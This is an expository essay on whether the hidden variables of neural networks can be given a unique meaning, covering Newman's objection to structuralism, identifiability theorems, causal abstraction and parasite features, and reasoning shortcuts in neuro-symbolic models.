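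Suppose a hidden unit has its lowest value for the lead rod and its highest for the iron one. Its values mirror a relation among the rods, but so would the values of almost any unit with random weights. The claim that they mirror length is stronger, though with three rods a random order would match length one time in six. Ten rods have 3,628,800 possible orders, so luck would be a very poor explanation for a match with length, provided someone had named length in advance. Testing more rods does not help if any relation is allowed.

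Newman considered two ways Russell might answer the objection. Russell might count only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones that are only lists of pairs. But once things have names, the names supply real relations, such as "denoted by letters of different alphabets". In the table, alphabetical order is such a relation. Or Russell might count only "important" relations. But if we know only which things the relations connect, we can't compare their importance.

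Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as one event's being causally next to another. Describing the structure that relation produces would then convey real information. But admitting such knowledge means giving up the claim that we know only structure, and it raises the question of what else we might know. Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928, and most readers have taken his letter as a concession. Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the letter's text is missing a crucial "not".

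The modern version of the objection concerns theories that keep their words for observable things but replace each theoretical term with "there is something that…". Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against the common mistake of thinking that such a sentence says only how many things exist. Consider the theory that the pavement is wet on exactly the rainy days, and that it rains only in winter. Its Ramsey sentence is "there is a set of days, all in winter, and the pavement is wet on exactly those days". One wet pavement in July would refute this. But the sentence is true as long as the pavement is wet only in winter, even if a sprinkler does all the wetting. A network's inputs and outputs can likewise show that its hidden units work without showing that any of them represents rain.

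### Natural, causal and usable relations

Structural realism has kept its appeal despite Newman's objection, partly because scientists often keep equations after rejecting the physical picture behind them. Augustin Fresnel's equations for light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory, although Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an ether that does not exist. Structural realists conclude that science gets the structure of the world right even when it is mistaken about what has that structure. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) adopts this view to tie truth to invariant mechanisms. It treats individual words as products of a chosen language, much as coordinates are products of a chosen frame.

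*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that a neural network's accurate predictions on new data would be a miracle if its representations did not at least roughly correspond to things in the world. Good predictions are evidence that a network has picked up something real, but they don't show which real thing it is. For example, if rods are all cut from one iron bar, their weight is proportional to their length, so a network could predict equally well by learning either.

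Most replies to Newman limit the relations that count. One limits them to natural relations, which reflect real similarities between things. This would remove alphabetical order from the table but leave both length and weight. Another requires a physical law under which the pavement must be wet on every day with the property in question. But the property "having a wet pavement" meets this requirement trivially, so we would still need a rule about which properties to allow. Free choice causes the same problem when researchers match networks to algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that existence proofs put no restriction on the mapping.

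Naming the domain in advance helps more. *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* (Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) argues that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language because they capture its modal structure, roughly what is possible and necessary in it. They can do this without revealing all of its causal structure. This claim is about a particular subject, so people can test it against sentences that speakers accept or reject.

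For a label inside a network, the most useful reply to Newman's objection is to look at what the system does with the structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from Newman's point that correspondences are easy to find and asks when one amounts to a representation. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, which each respond to a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, and several models of route planning suggest that the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the rat reaches its goal because the pattern among the cells matches the layout of the place.

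Williams divides this requirement into two. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, the differences might match some pattern outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the correspondence must help explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the match wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

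Researchers can test sensitivity by intervening. In an experiment that Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to its activations. When they added the same list while the model was processing "China", its output moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this list is at best part of the mechanism. The result is still evidence about what the model uses, which a matching pattern alone cannot provide.

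Success is harder to define for a system that processes only text. Other researchers found that language models' activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours. But the ways people use colour words may mirror those similarities too, so a model could be relying on the words alone. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about the capital, but it may be right about the word most likely to come next. Training on next-word prediction rewards likely words. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for their meaning, which gives a better reason to say that the model's task concerns cities. On this account, what an internal structure represents depends partly on the model's history, so it can't be determined by inspecting the structure alone.

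Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, they agree more about which inputs are similar, because they are all approximating one reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that this agreement doesn't determine what the models represent, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, it could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". Two models that group the same horses with dogs would agree perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show which of these they represent.

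The agreement may also be weaker than it looked. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models are more likely to show similarities by chance. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although some local similarities remained. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does for the parts of the model that use it, much as Williams does.

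Structural likeness isn't necessary for representation either. Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that some ways of encoding words for a language model have no meaningful structural relation to what they encode. A word's number in a list can stand for the word without resembling it, as a telephone number stands for a household.

### Four symmetries and one link to the world

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, January 2026) is a position paper that tries to define interpretability in purely formal terms. It proposes four symmetries, meaning transformations that leave some structure intact, and calls a model interpretable for a given person if the model satisfies all four.

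An example shows what each one contributes. A network has two hidden units, one that is high on rainy days and one that is high on days when the sprinkler runs, and it predicts wet pavement if either is high. Suppose we swap the names of the two units.

| Symmetry | What it requires | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the model's outputs | Still holds |
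| Information invariance | The model keeps only the information the task needs | Still holds |
| Structural invariance | The model has a form the user can reason about | Still holds |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's terms apply to the same objects as the user's | Fails |

Inference equivariance requires that a user get the same answer by running the model and translating its output as by translating the input and predicting the output with their own mental model. The example meets this requirement because "wet if either is high" works whichever unit is named "rain". If one unit had more influence than the other, the user could swap the weights in their mental model along with the names. Neither the amount of information in the units nor the form of the calculation depends on the units' names.

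Barbiero and colleagues say that three of their four symmetries, all except information invariance, refer to a human user. That is correct, but a symmetry can refer to a user without linking the model to the world. Their example for structural invariance is a model that answers yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot reproduce it, but a researcher who also knows functions with a bend in them can. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher and not to the student, although its variables stand for the same things in both cases.

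Concept-closure invariance is different because its definition of a concept includes objects. A concept pairs a set of terms with the set of objects to which all those terms apply. The set must include every term in the vocabulary that is true of all those objects. Translating "black" as "noir" preserves the concept, since both words apply to the same things, but translating it as "un" does not. In the rain example, a day when it rains and the sprinkler is off shows that someone has swapped the names.

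So this symmetry supplies the external link that the other three lack, but the link comes from people who decide which objects are black. To explain how a model can learn human concepts, the paper fits the model to correct labels, which the mathematics takes as given. The paper also says that concept bottleneck models satisfy this symmetry by construction. Their architecture provides a unit for each of the user's concepts, but only training and testing on labelled objects can show whether each unit responds to the right objects.

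A poor choice of objects also weakens the link. If the collection consists of black discs and white squares, "black" and "round" apply to the same things, so by the paper's definition they belong to a single concept, and a translation that turns "black" into "round" passes the test. The translation would fail if the collection also included a white disc.

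## Theorems on which constraints leave a single reading of a network

A model's hidden numbers can change in far more complicated ways than a swap of two names and still satisfy every constraint. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the data and the constraints determine it, up to stated harmless changes such as reordering. The uniqueness theorem for rods is a result of this kind, since it determines lengths up to a choice of unit. Researchers have looked for similar theorems about learned models. Some concern models whose hidden variables must be statistically independent, and others concern networks whose internal states must have the effects that a known algorithm predicts.

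### Age, hair colour and a rotation

Suppose engineers train a model to compress each portrait in a collection into two numbers and then redraw the portrait from them. They hope that one number will represent age and the other hair colour. The portraits are unlabelled, so the engineers add the constraint that the two numbers must be independent, meaning that knowing one does not help to predict the other.

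Let z₁ be age and z₂ be hair colour, from dark to fair. Assume for now that they are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Now combine them:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Sums and differences of independent normal variables are also normal. The variances of a and b are both (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together, is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables built in this way from normal ones, zero covariance guarantees independence. So a and b are independent standard normal variables, just like z₁ and z₂.

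A person who scores 1.4 for age and 0.2 for hair colour has an a of 1.13 and a b of 0.85. Adding these and dividing by √2 gives back 1.4, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives back 0.2, so the model can redraw the portrait perfectly from a and b. But raising a makes the person both older and fairer-haired, and neither a nor b measures age alone. Apart from a change of sign, the formulas rotate the plane by 45 degrees. Two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud of points, so they stay independent after a rotation by any angle, and independence therefore cannot identify which pair is age and hair colour.

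A further problem is that age and hair colour are not independent in real portraits, because hair turns grey with age. A constraint that requires the two numbers to be exactly independent would therefore rule out the intended meaning, in which one number is age and the other is hair colour.

### Why flexible models make it worse

Only the normal distribution gives a round cloud, but other distributions have the same problem if the model can apply any nonlinear function to its variables. For example, if two independent variables are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can convert each to the normal value at the same percentile, rotate the pair with the formulas above, and convert the results back to percentiles. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91) and finally (0.82, 0.82). The new variables are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but each mixes both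 of the old ones. A flexible enough network can undo all three steps and so produce the same data from the new variables.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues used this argument in 2019 to prove that, for any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many reversible functions mix all of them and still give variables with exactly the same distribution. They also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods of the time. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

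Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent variables can easily be constructed from almost any data. For example, people's heights and weights are related, but if we replace each height by its percentile, and each weight by its percentile among people of the same height, the two new numbers are independent. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair. Finding independent variables in a flexible model is therefore very weak evidence that those variables produced the data.

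### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The hidden variables are easier to identify if the observed data are weighted sums of them. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independence determines the variables in such linear models if at most one of them is normally distributed. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be two independent fair coins, each scored +1 or −1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, up to scale, and these are not independent because one is 0 exactly when the other is not.

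Recorded labels can help even when every variable is normally distributed. Suppose the portraits come from two cities. In the first, both variables have a variance of 1. In the second, age has a variance of 4 and the other variable still has a variance of 1. The rotated variables a and b then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second city, which is a correlation of 0.6, so requiring independence within each city rules out the rotation. The label has to affect the variables differently, because if both variances had risen to 4, a and b would have been independent in both cities. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that similar requirements work for a broad class of nonlinear models if the labels take enough different values.

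Interventions distinguish the right description from the wrong one more directly. If a photographer could raise someone's age score by 1 without changing their hair colour, a and b would both rise by 0.71, but only one number would change in the right description. Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in linear models, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the right description, and that leaving out even one can make two different models impossible to tell apart.

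Sparsity is the assumption that only a few of many possible variables are active at once, as a photograph shows only a few of the world's objects. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) combines this assumption with a theorem about networks trained to classify. By this theorem, a network's activations are a linear function of the hidden variables if every variable matters for the classification and no two settings of the variables produce the same activations. Sparsity then determines the variables themselves, up to their order.

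Suppose a network has two units, and an elephant produces the activations (1, 0), a ball (0, 1) and a tree (1, 1). The activations (1, 1) could then mean a tree or an elephant with a ball. The sparsest answer is the tree, which is correct if each picture shows only one object but often wrong if elephants and balls commonly appear together. The theorems about sparse codes give the maximum number of objects that can be present for the sparsest answer to be guaranteed correct, which is one in this network.

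| Added assumption | What can still change | What researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| The data are weighted sums of independent variables, at most one of them normal | Order, sign and scale | Whether the recovered variables are independent and not normal |
| Recorded labels affect the variables differently | Order, and a separate rescaling or bending of each variable | Whether the recovered variables are independent within each label |
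| Each intervention changes one known variable | Scale | Whether each intervention moves only one recovered variable |
| Few variables are active at once, and the network encodes them linearly | Order, and scale unless a convention fixes it | Whether a few recovered variables are enough to describe new data |

Every check in the table concerns the recovered variables, because nobody can see the true ones. Some checks are weaker than they look because the method enforces the property they test. A method that searches for sparse codes, for example, will return sparse codes. Testing a consequence that the method does not enforce is more informative. If the activations are a linear function of the objects in a picture, the activations for an elephant plus those for a pink ball should roughly equal those for a picture of both. Klindt and colleagues found this in an image network. Across ten examples,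 the match was much closer than a baseline for the activations, but not for the raw pixels.

Retraining provides another test. If the variables are identifiable, two runs should agree up to the changes in the table. If they do not, either an assumption has failed or training did not reach a good solution. Even when the runs agree, people still have to name the variables. Klindt and colleagues cite work by Faruqui and colleagues in which people tried to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word representations and 71% when they came from sparse ones. Sparse variables are apparently easier to name, though people can agree on a wrong name.

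### Swapping a network's internal states

Theorems about hidden variables concern how data relate to activations, not how the network then uses those activations. Causal abstraction addresses that use. It is the claim that a network implements a given algorithm because changes to its internal states have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

A standard example is a psychology task in which someone sees two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "yes" if the shapes match within both pairs or differ within both pairs, and "no" otherwise. Circle–circle with star–star is a "yes", as is circle–square with star–moon, but circle–circle with star–moon is a "no". The obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then checks whether those two answers agree.

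To test whether a network works this way, researchers use an interchange intervention:

1. They run the network on a source input, such as square–triangle with sun–sun, and record the activations that supposedly store whether the first pair matches. In this case it does not.
2. They run the network on a base input, such as circle–circle with star–moon. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no".
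3. They run the base input again, but partway through they overwrite those activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish.
4. They make the same change in the algorithm. With the first answer switched to "does not match", neither pair matches, so the algorithm now answers "yes".

The network passes if it also outputs "yes". Neither input alone produces that answer, so the network cannot pass by copying the source's answer. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the share the network passes as its interchange intervention accuracy. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no task.

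Networks seldom keep each variable in its own set of units, so researchers usually first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method that keeps the network fixed and trains the map so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect.

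In 2022 Geiger and colleagues also reversed the procedure with interchange intervention training, which keeps the map fixed and changes the network's weights until the network passes the tests. Passing the tests thus becomes a structural constraint, which is more demanding than summing to one because the later layers must respond correctly to combinations of states that no single input produces.

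### Any network, any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test excludes almost nothing if the alignment map can be any reversible function. For any algorithm that solves the task, some such map makes the network pass every interchange test. They assumed that the network solves the task and that its possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can. They also assumed that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. Finally, the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

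The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can recover the input from them, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and write it into one coordinate. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that may match no real input. The map can send each such combination to unused activations that happen to produce the predicted output, and there are always enough of these because activations are continuous. The map itself therefore computes the algorithm. Newman's objection relies on a similar freedom to choose any relation that fits.

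The researchers also trained three kinds of map, because a theorem that such maps exist does not show that anyone can find them. The identity map leaves the units as they are. The linear maps rotate or reflect the space of activations. The nonlinear maps are small reversible networks.

On the task with two pairs, a trained network with three layers of 16 units answered more than 99% of questions correctly. With linear maps, the score for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had already merged the two comparisons by then. With a nonlinear map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

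The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores which of the two people is giving. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet nonlinear maps scored 100% on all four when their weights were still random. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, at about the stage when the model could do the task.

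Some maps were impossible to learn in practice. One candidate algorithm for the task with pairs keeps a copy of the first object, and its score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The network still had the information, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs gave the same activations. But inputs at least about 0.085 apart could end up only 0.0006 apart after one layer. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, apparently by memorising them, but it never exceeded 55% on 1,280,000 examples.

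The same weakness appeared in the language experiment. When the test sentences used names the maps had not been trained on, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well. Testing on new material could therefore distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

It is harder to distinguish two algorithms that both solve the task. Let A, B and C each say whether a pair of objects matches. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first formula and another follow the second. This table gives the scores in the layer that the training targeted:

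| Network trained to follow | Formula tested | Identity and linear maps | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The same | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | About 75% | Nearly perfect |
| B and (A or C) | The same | Perfect | Perfect |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | About 65% | Perfect |

Training gave each network a particular structure, which the simple maps could detect. The nonlinear map hid the difference, even when scored on held-out examples.

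### Control without explanation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but denies that it is a disaster. The paper defines implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. If that class includes every reversible map, a network does implement all those algorithms, in the minimal sense that the map shows how to intervene on the network to get each predicted effect. A claim of implementation that is true in this sense may still explain very little.

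A small circuit illustrates this. One unit records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else uses it. A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies that answer. No unit records whether the second pair matches, but someone could still calculate it from the two units, because the second pair matches exactly when the first unit's value agrees with the final answer. With this translation, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. But to "set" the first comparison, a researcher has to rewire the second unit so that it depends only on the last two objects. Most people would say that the circuit works differently from the algorithm.

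The paper answers that we want explanations to predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child solves it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, they should also succeed with arrows. A map fitted to one set of inputs gives no reason to expect this if it has little to do with how the system works. The paper also cites Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to locate causal variables. Those variables helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

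This reply fits the experiment with new names better than it fits the two formulas, because a nonlinear map for the wrong formula also succeeded on new examples of the same type. Ordinary held-out data are therefore too easy a test. The new cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that would affect the two explanations differently. If two formulas always give the same answer, we can tell them apart only by what happens inside the network.

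### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps, like more powerful nonlinear ones, can find variables that a network does not use. Forbidding nonlinear maps is therefore not enough to rule out such variables.

One thought experiment adds a unit to a copy of a language model. The unit is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this unit, so the copy behaves the same as the original. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Gender doesn't affect verbs in English, so changing the subject's gender should not change "is" to "are".

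A linear map can combine unrelated directions into a single variable. We can write the model's state as a pair of numbers, with the gender unit first and the verb direction second. A negative second number leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". "The man" might give (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5). We can then treat the diagonal between the two directions as one variable and swap its value from the woman's sentence into the man's. The two states differ by √2 along the diagonal, so the swap adds 1 to both of the man's numbers. His state becomes (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". The difference in gender has changed the verb, although the model has no connection between the two. The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature.

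Their theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can always do this. One direction must separate two classes of input, and another must steer the output. The map multiplies differences along the first direction and adds them to the second, so the multiplier must be large enough that swaps between classes change the output, but small enough that swaps within a class don't. Suppose inputs from different classes differ by at least 2 and inputs from the same class by at most 0.1, and that a push of more than 0.8 along the second direction always changes the output while a push of less than 0.2 never does. Any multiplier between 0.4 and 2 then works. The researchers prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions.

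The more worrying case is an explanation that researchers might believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If a language model does the same, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier researchers using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, and the swaps then worked well.

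Further tests suggested that the model did not normally use the two dimensions to carry. Removing them from its activations reduced its accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this alone is not conclusive. The researchers then trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when there is a carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model was carrying. The model may still have a carry variable in some form that these maps cannot find.

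For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the tested model does perform, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs. But for the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024, in which one direction varies with the input but has no effect, and another has an effect but is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* instead asks whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, but concedes that this is hard to define. It treats them as unrelated if either the features are unrelated in the training data or the directions do not interact in the network. The first condition clearly holds for gender and verb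 number. It fails for carrying, which is related to the tens digit, so the diagnosis for carrying depends on the other tests.

### What could justify a linear map

Causal abstraction permits the same changes that made age unidentifiable in the portraits. Rotations were a problem there because nothing in the data favoured one angle over another. In an interchange test, the effects of the swaps are supposed to favour one angle, but with parasite features they favour an angle that the network does not use. In both settings, an internal variable has a definite meaning only if something outside the test limits the maps between the variable and the activations.

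One good reason to prefer linear maps is that each layer of a network starts by adding up weighted activations, so it can easily read information that earlier layers stored linearly. The theorem that Klindt and colleagues describe would give a deeper reason, since it implies that a trained classifier stores its hidden variables linearly. But the theorem depends on assumptions about how the world produces the data, and they call the idea of such a process "somewhat controversial". It also doesn't establish whether later layers use a variable. For example, a network can store the gender of a subject perfectly linearly without that gender influencing the verb.

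Linear maps can also miss real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encode a symbol's identity as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's magnitude. The networks use both variables, but no linear map can separate them.

The linear restriction matters even when a comparison of networks doesn't name any variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) judges whether two networks use the same method by comparing their activations and those of altered versions that should work in the same way. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the procedures sort the numbers and two count them. On a scale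 where 1 means that two groups of networks cannot be distinguished by their activations, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. The comparison worked where the right answer was known, but it measures similarity only up to linear maps, so it could treat two networks as different when they store the same variables in differently curved forms.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the linear scores matched their language model's real ability more closely than the nonlinear scores did. They were tempted to conclude that the model's representations are linear, but said they could not turn this intuition into an argument. They recommended choosing the class of maps case by case.

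## Experiments in which networks obey logical rules with the wrong concepts

Engineers can build an algorithm into a model instead of searching a trained network for one. In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network assigns concepts to an input, such as the digits shown in two images, and then a fixed rule, such as addition, derives the answer from those concepts. The rule uses the concepts by name, but the names may not match what the network has learned.

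Labelling every concept is expensive, so people usually train these models on the final answers alone. This allows reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gives right answers and satisfies the rule while assigning the wrong concepts to its inputs. A shortcut differs from leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, works with probabilities. Suppose it receives an image of a 2 and an image of a 3. The network gives the first image probability 0.9 of being "2" and 0.1 of being "3", and the second 0.8 of being "3" and 0.2 of being "2". The rule layer adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce each sum. A sum of 5 can come from 2 + 3 or from 3 + 2, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct sum. But if the network consistently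 swapped "2" and "3", the probability of 5 would still be 0.74, and training on this pair would not correct the swap.

Other systems keep the rule as a final layer or use it only as a penalty during training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains that switching between these systems does not remove the basic problem. Once the concepts are certain, all of them follow ordinary logic, so a consistent mix-up of concepts that gives the right answers in one system gives them in all.

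### Four readings of four digits

Suppose a single classifier, f, looks at images of the digits 0 to 3 and outputs one of those four digits for each. Its training data are pairs of images with their sums. At first there are only two kinds of pair: a 0 with a 1, which sum to 1, and a 2 with a 3, which sum to 5. In this range, only 0 and 1 add up to 1, and only 2 and 3 add up to 5. So f can have each pair of digits the right way round or reversed, which makes four possible readings, three of them wrong. This table shows the sum that each reading gives for these pairs and for two more:

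| Reading | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 swapped | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 swapped | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Both swapped | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A million more images of the first two pairs would not help, because all four readings give the correct sums for them. Adding the pair of 1 and 2, with its sum of 3, rules out the two single swaps but not the double swap, which turns 1 + 2 into 0 + 3. Adding a pair of two 0s then leaves only the correct reading. No other digit gives 0 when doubled, so this pair works as well as labeling its images as 0s.

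Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat such problems as sets of equations and ask how many solutions they have. They argue that shortcuts arise from symmetries of the constraints, which here are relabellings of the digits that keep every valid reading valid. The first two pairs have four symmetries: change nothing, swap 0 and 1, swap 2 and 3, or make both swaps. Applying these to the correct reading produces exactly the four rows of the table. Adding the pair of 1 and 2 leaves only "change nothing" and the double swap, and adding the pair of 0s removes the double swap.

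These symmetries resemble the admissible transformations of measurement theory, because they leave every constraint satisfied. Changing metres to feet is harmless as long as everyone knows the unit, but a classifier that labels every 1 as "0" is wrong if the rule already takes "0" to mean zero.

Checking single swaps does not find every shortcut. Once the data includes the pair of 1 and 2, swapping any two digits breaks at least one sum, but the double swap still breaks none. Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out all single swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a set of constraints to have a unique solution. In their counterexample, each of three outputs must be one more than the previous one, wrapping from 2 back to 0. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this.

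Constraints can leave several readings even when their only symmetry is the one that changes nothing. Suppose a classifier must use each of the digits 0, 1 and 2 once, and the training data show only that a 0 is smaller than a 1. It could read images of 0, 1 and 2, in that order, as (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 1) or (1, 2, 0). Swapping the outputs 1 and 2 turns the first reading into the second, but it turns the third into (2, 1, 0), which makes the 0 larger than the 1. Every other relabelling, except the one that changes nothing, also fails for at least one reading. Takemura and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their check searches directly for alternative solutions. That search is intractable in the worst case, but it took under a second on eight benchmarks, with a limit of 10,000 solutions.

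### Pedestrians and red lights

A shortcut in a driving system is more worrying. BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images labelled with what the car should do. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" whenever either is present will always stop correctly, and so will a network that systematically confuses the two.

More data can't fix this, even if the images include every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the stopping rule treats pedestrians and red lights exactly the same way. New pairs helped in the digit example because addition treats the digits differently.

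Marconato and colleagues point out that the shortcut is harmless if the network only has to give correct answers under the same rule. It causes problems when someone relies on the concepts. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. An engineer might also use the network's "pedestrian" output to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, but the proof would not be about actual pedestrians. In a hypothetical example, someone puts the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives on when there are people in the road.

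The full driving task has 21 concept outputs. Takemura and colleagues found at least 10,000 wrong readings of it, even when they required each output to have a different concept. They described the task with at most eight synthetic samples, so the full data might leave fewer wrong readings. They then added labels one at a time until only one reading remained, which took 21 labels, one for each output. On a second driving benchmark, also with 21 outputs, the procedure failed to finish within 100 rounds. This seems to conflict with their theory, because each round should fix a new output, so 21 rounds should be enough to leave only one reading.

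### When the network also learns the rule

A concept bottleneck model usually also learns the final step from concepts to answers. It can therefore go wrong in more ways, but some relabellings become harmless. Suppose a network outputs "7" for every 3 and "3" for every 7, but its learned rule treats "7" as three and "3" as seven. Someone who compares a few outputs with the images can find the swap and correct the names.

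Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, build this into a definition. A model has the intended semantics if it meets two conditions:

1. Each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from the order of the concepts and a one-to-one renaming of each concept's values.
2. The learned rule undoes the reordering and renaming, and then applies the correct rule.

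A model that fits the training data perfectly but fails at least one of the two conditions has a joint reasoning shortcut. Its concepts, its rule, or both may be wrong.

In their main example, MNIST-SumParity, a network must determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 9 is odd or even. The network can classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. Given a 7 and a 4, it then adds 1 and 0 and correctly answers "odd". It will get every other pair right too, although it has only two digit concepts instead of ten. This mapping is not a symmetry, because it merges several digits into one and so cannot be undone.

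More shortcuts are possible when the network learns the rule than when the correct rule is fixed. In a reduced version of the task with only the lowest few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 63 shortcuts with the fixed rule and about 111,000 with a learned rule. Most of the 111,000 differ only in what the rule would do with concepts that the network never outputs, and counting each set of duplicates once leaves about 127. The gap widens as digits are added. In the largest version they counted, there were about 262,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million with a learned one, again without duplicates.

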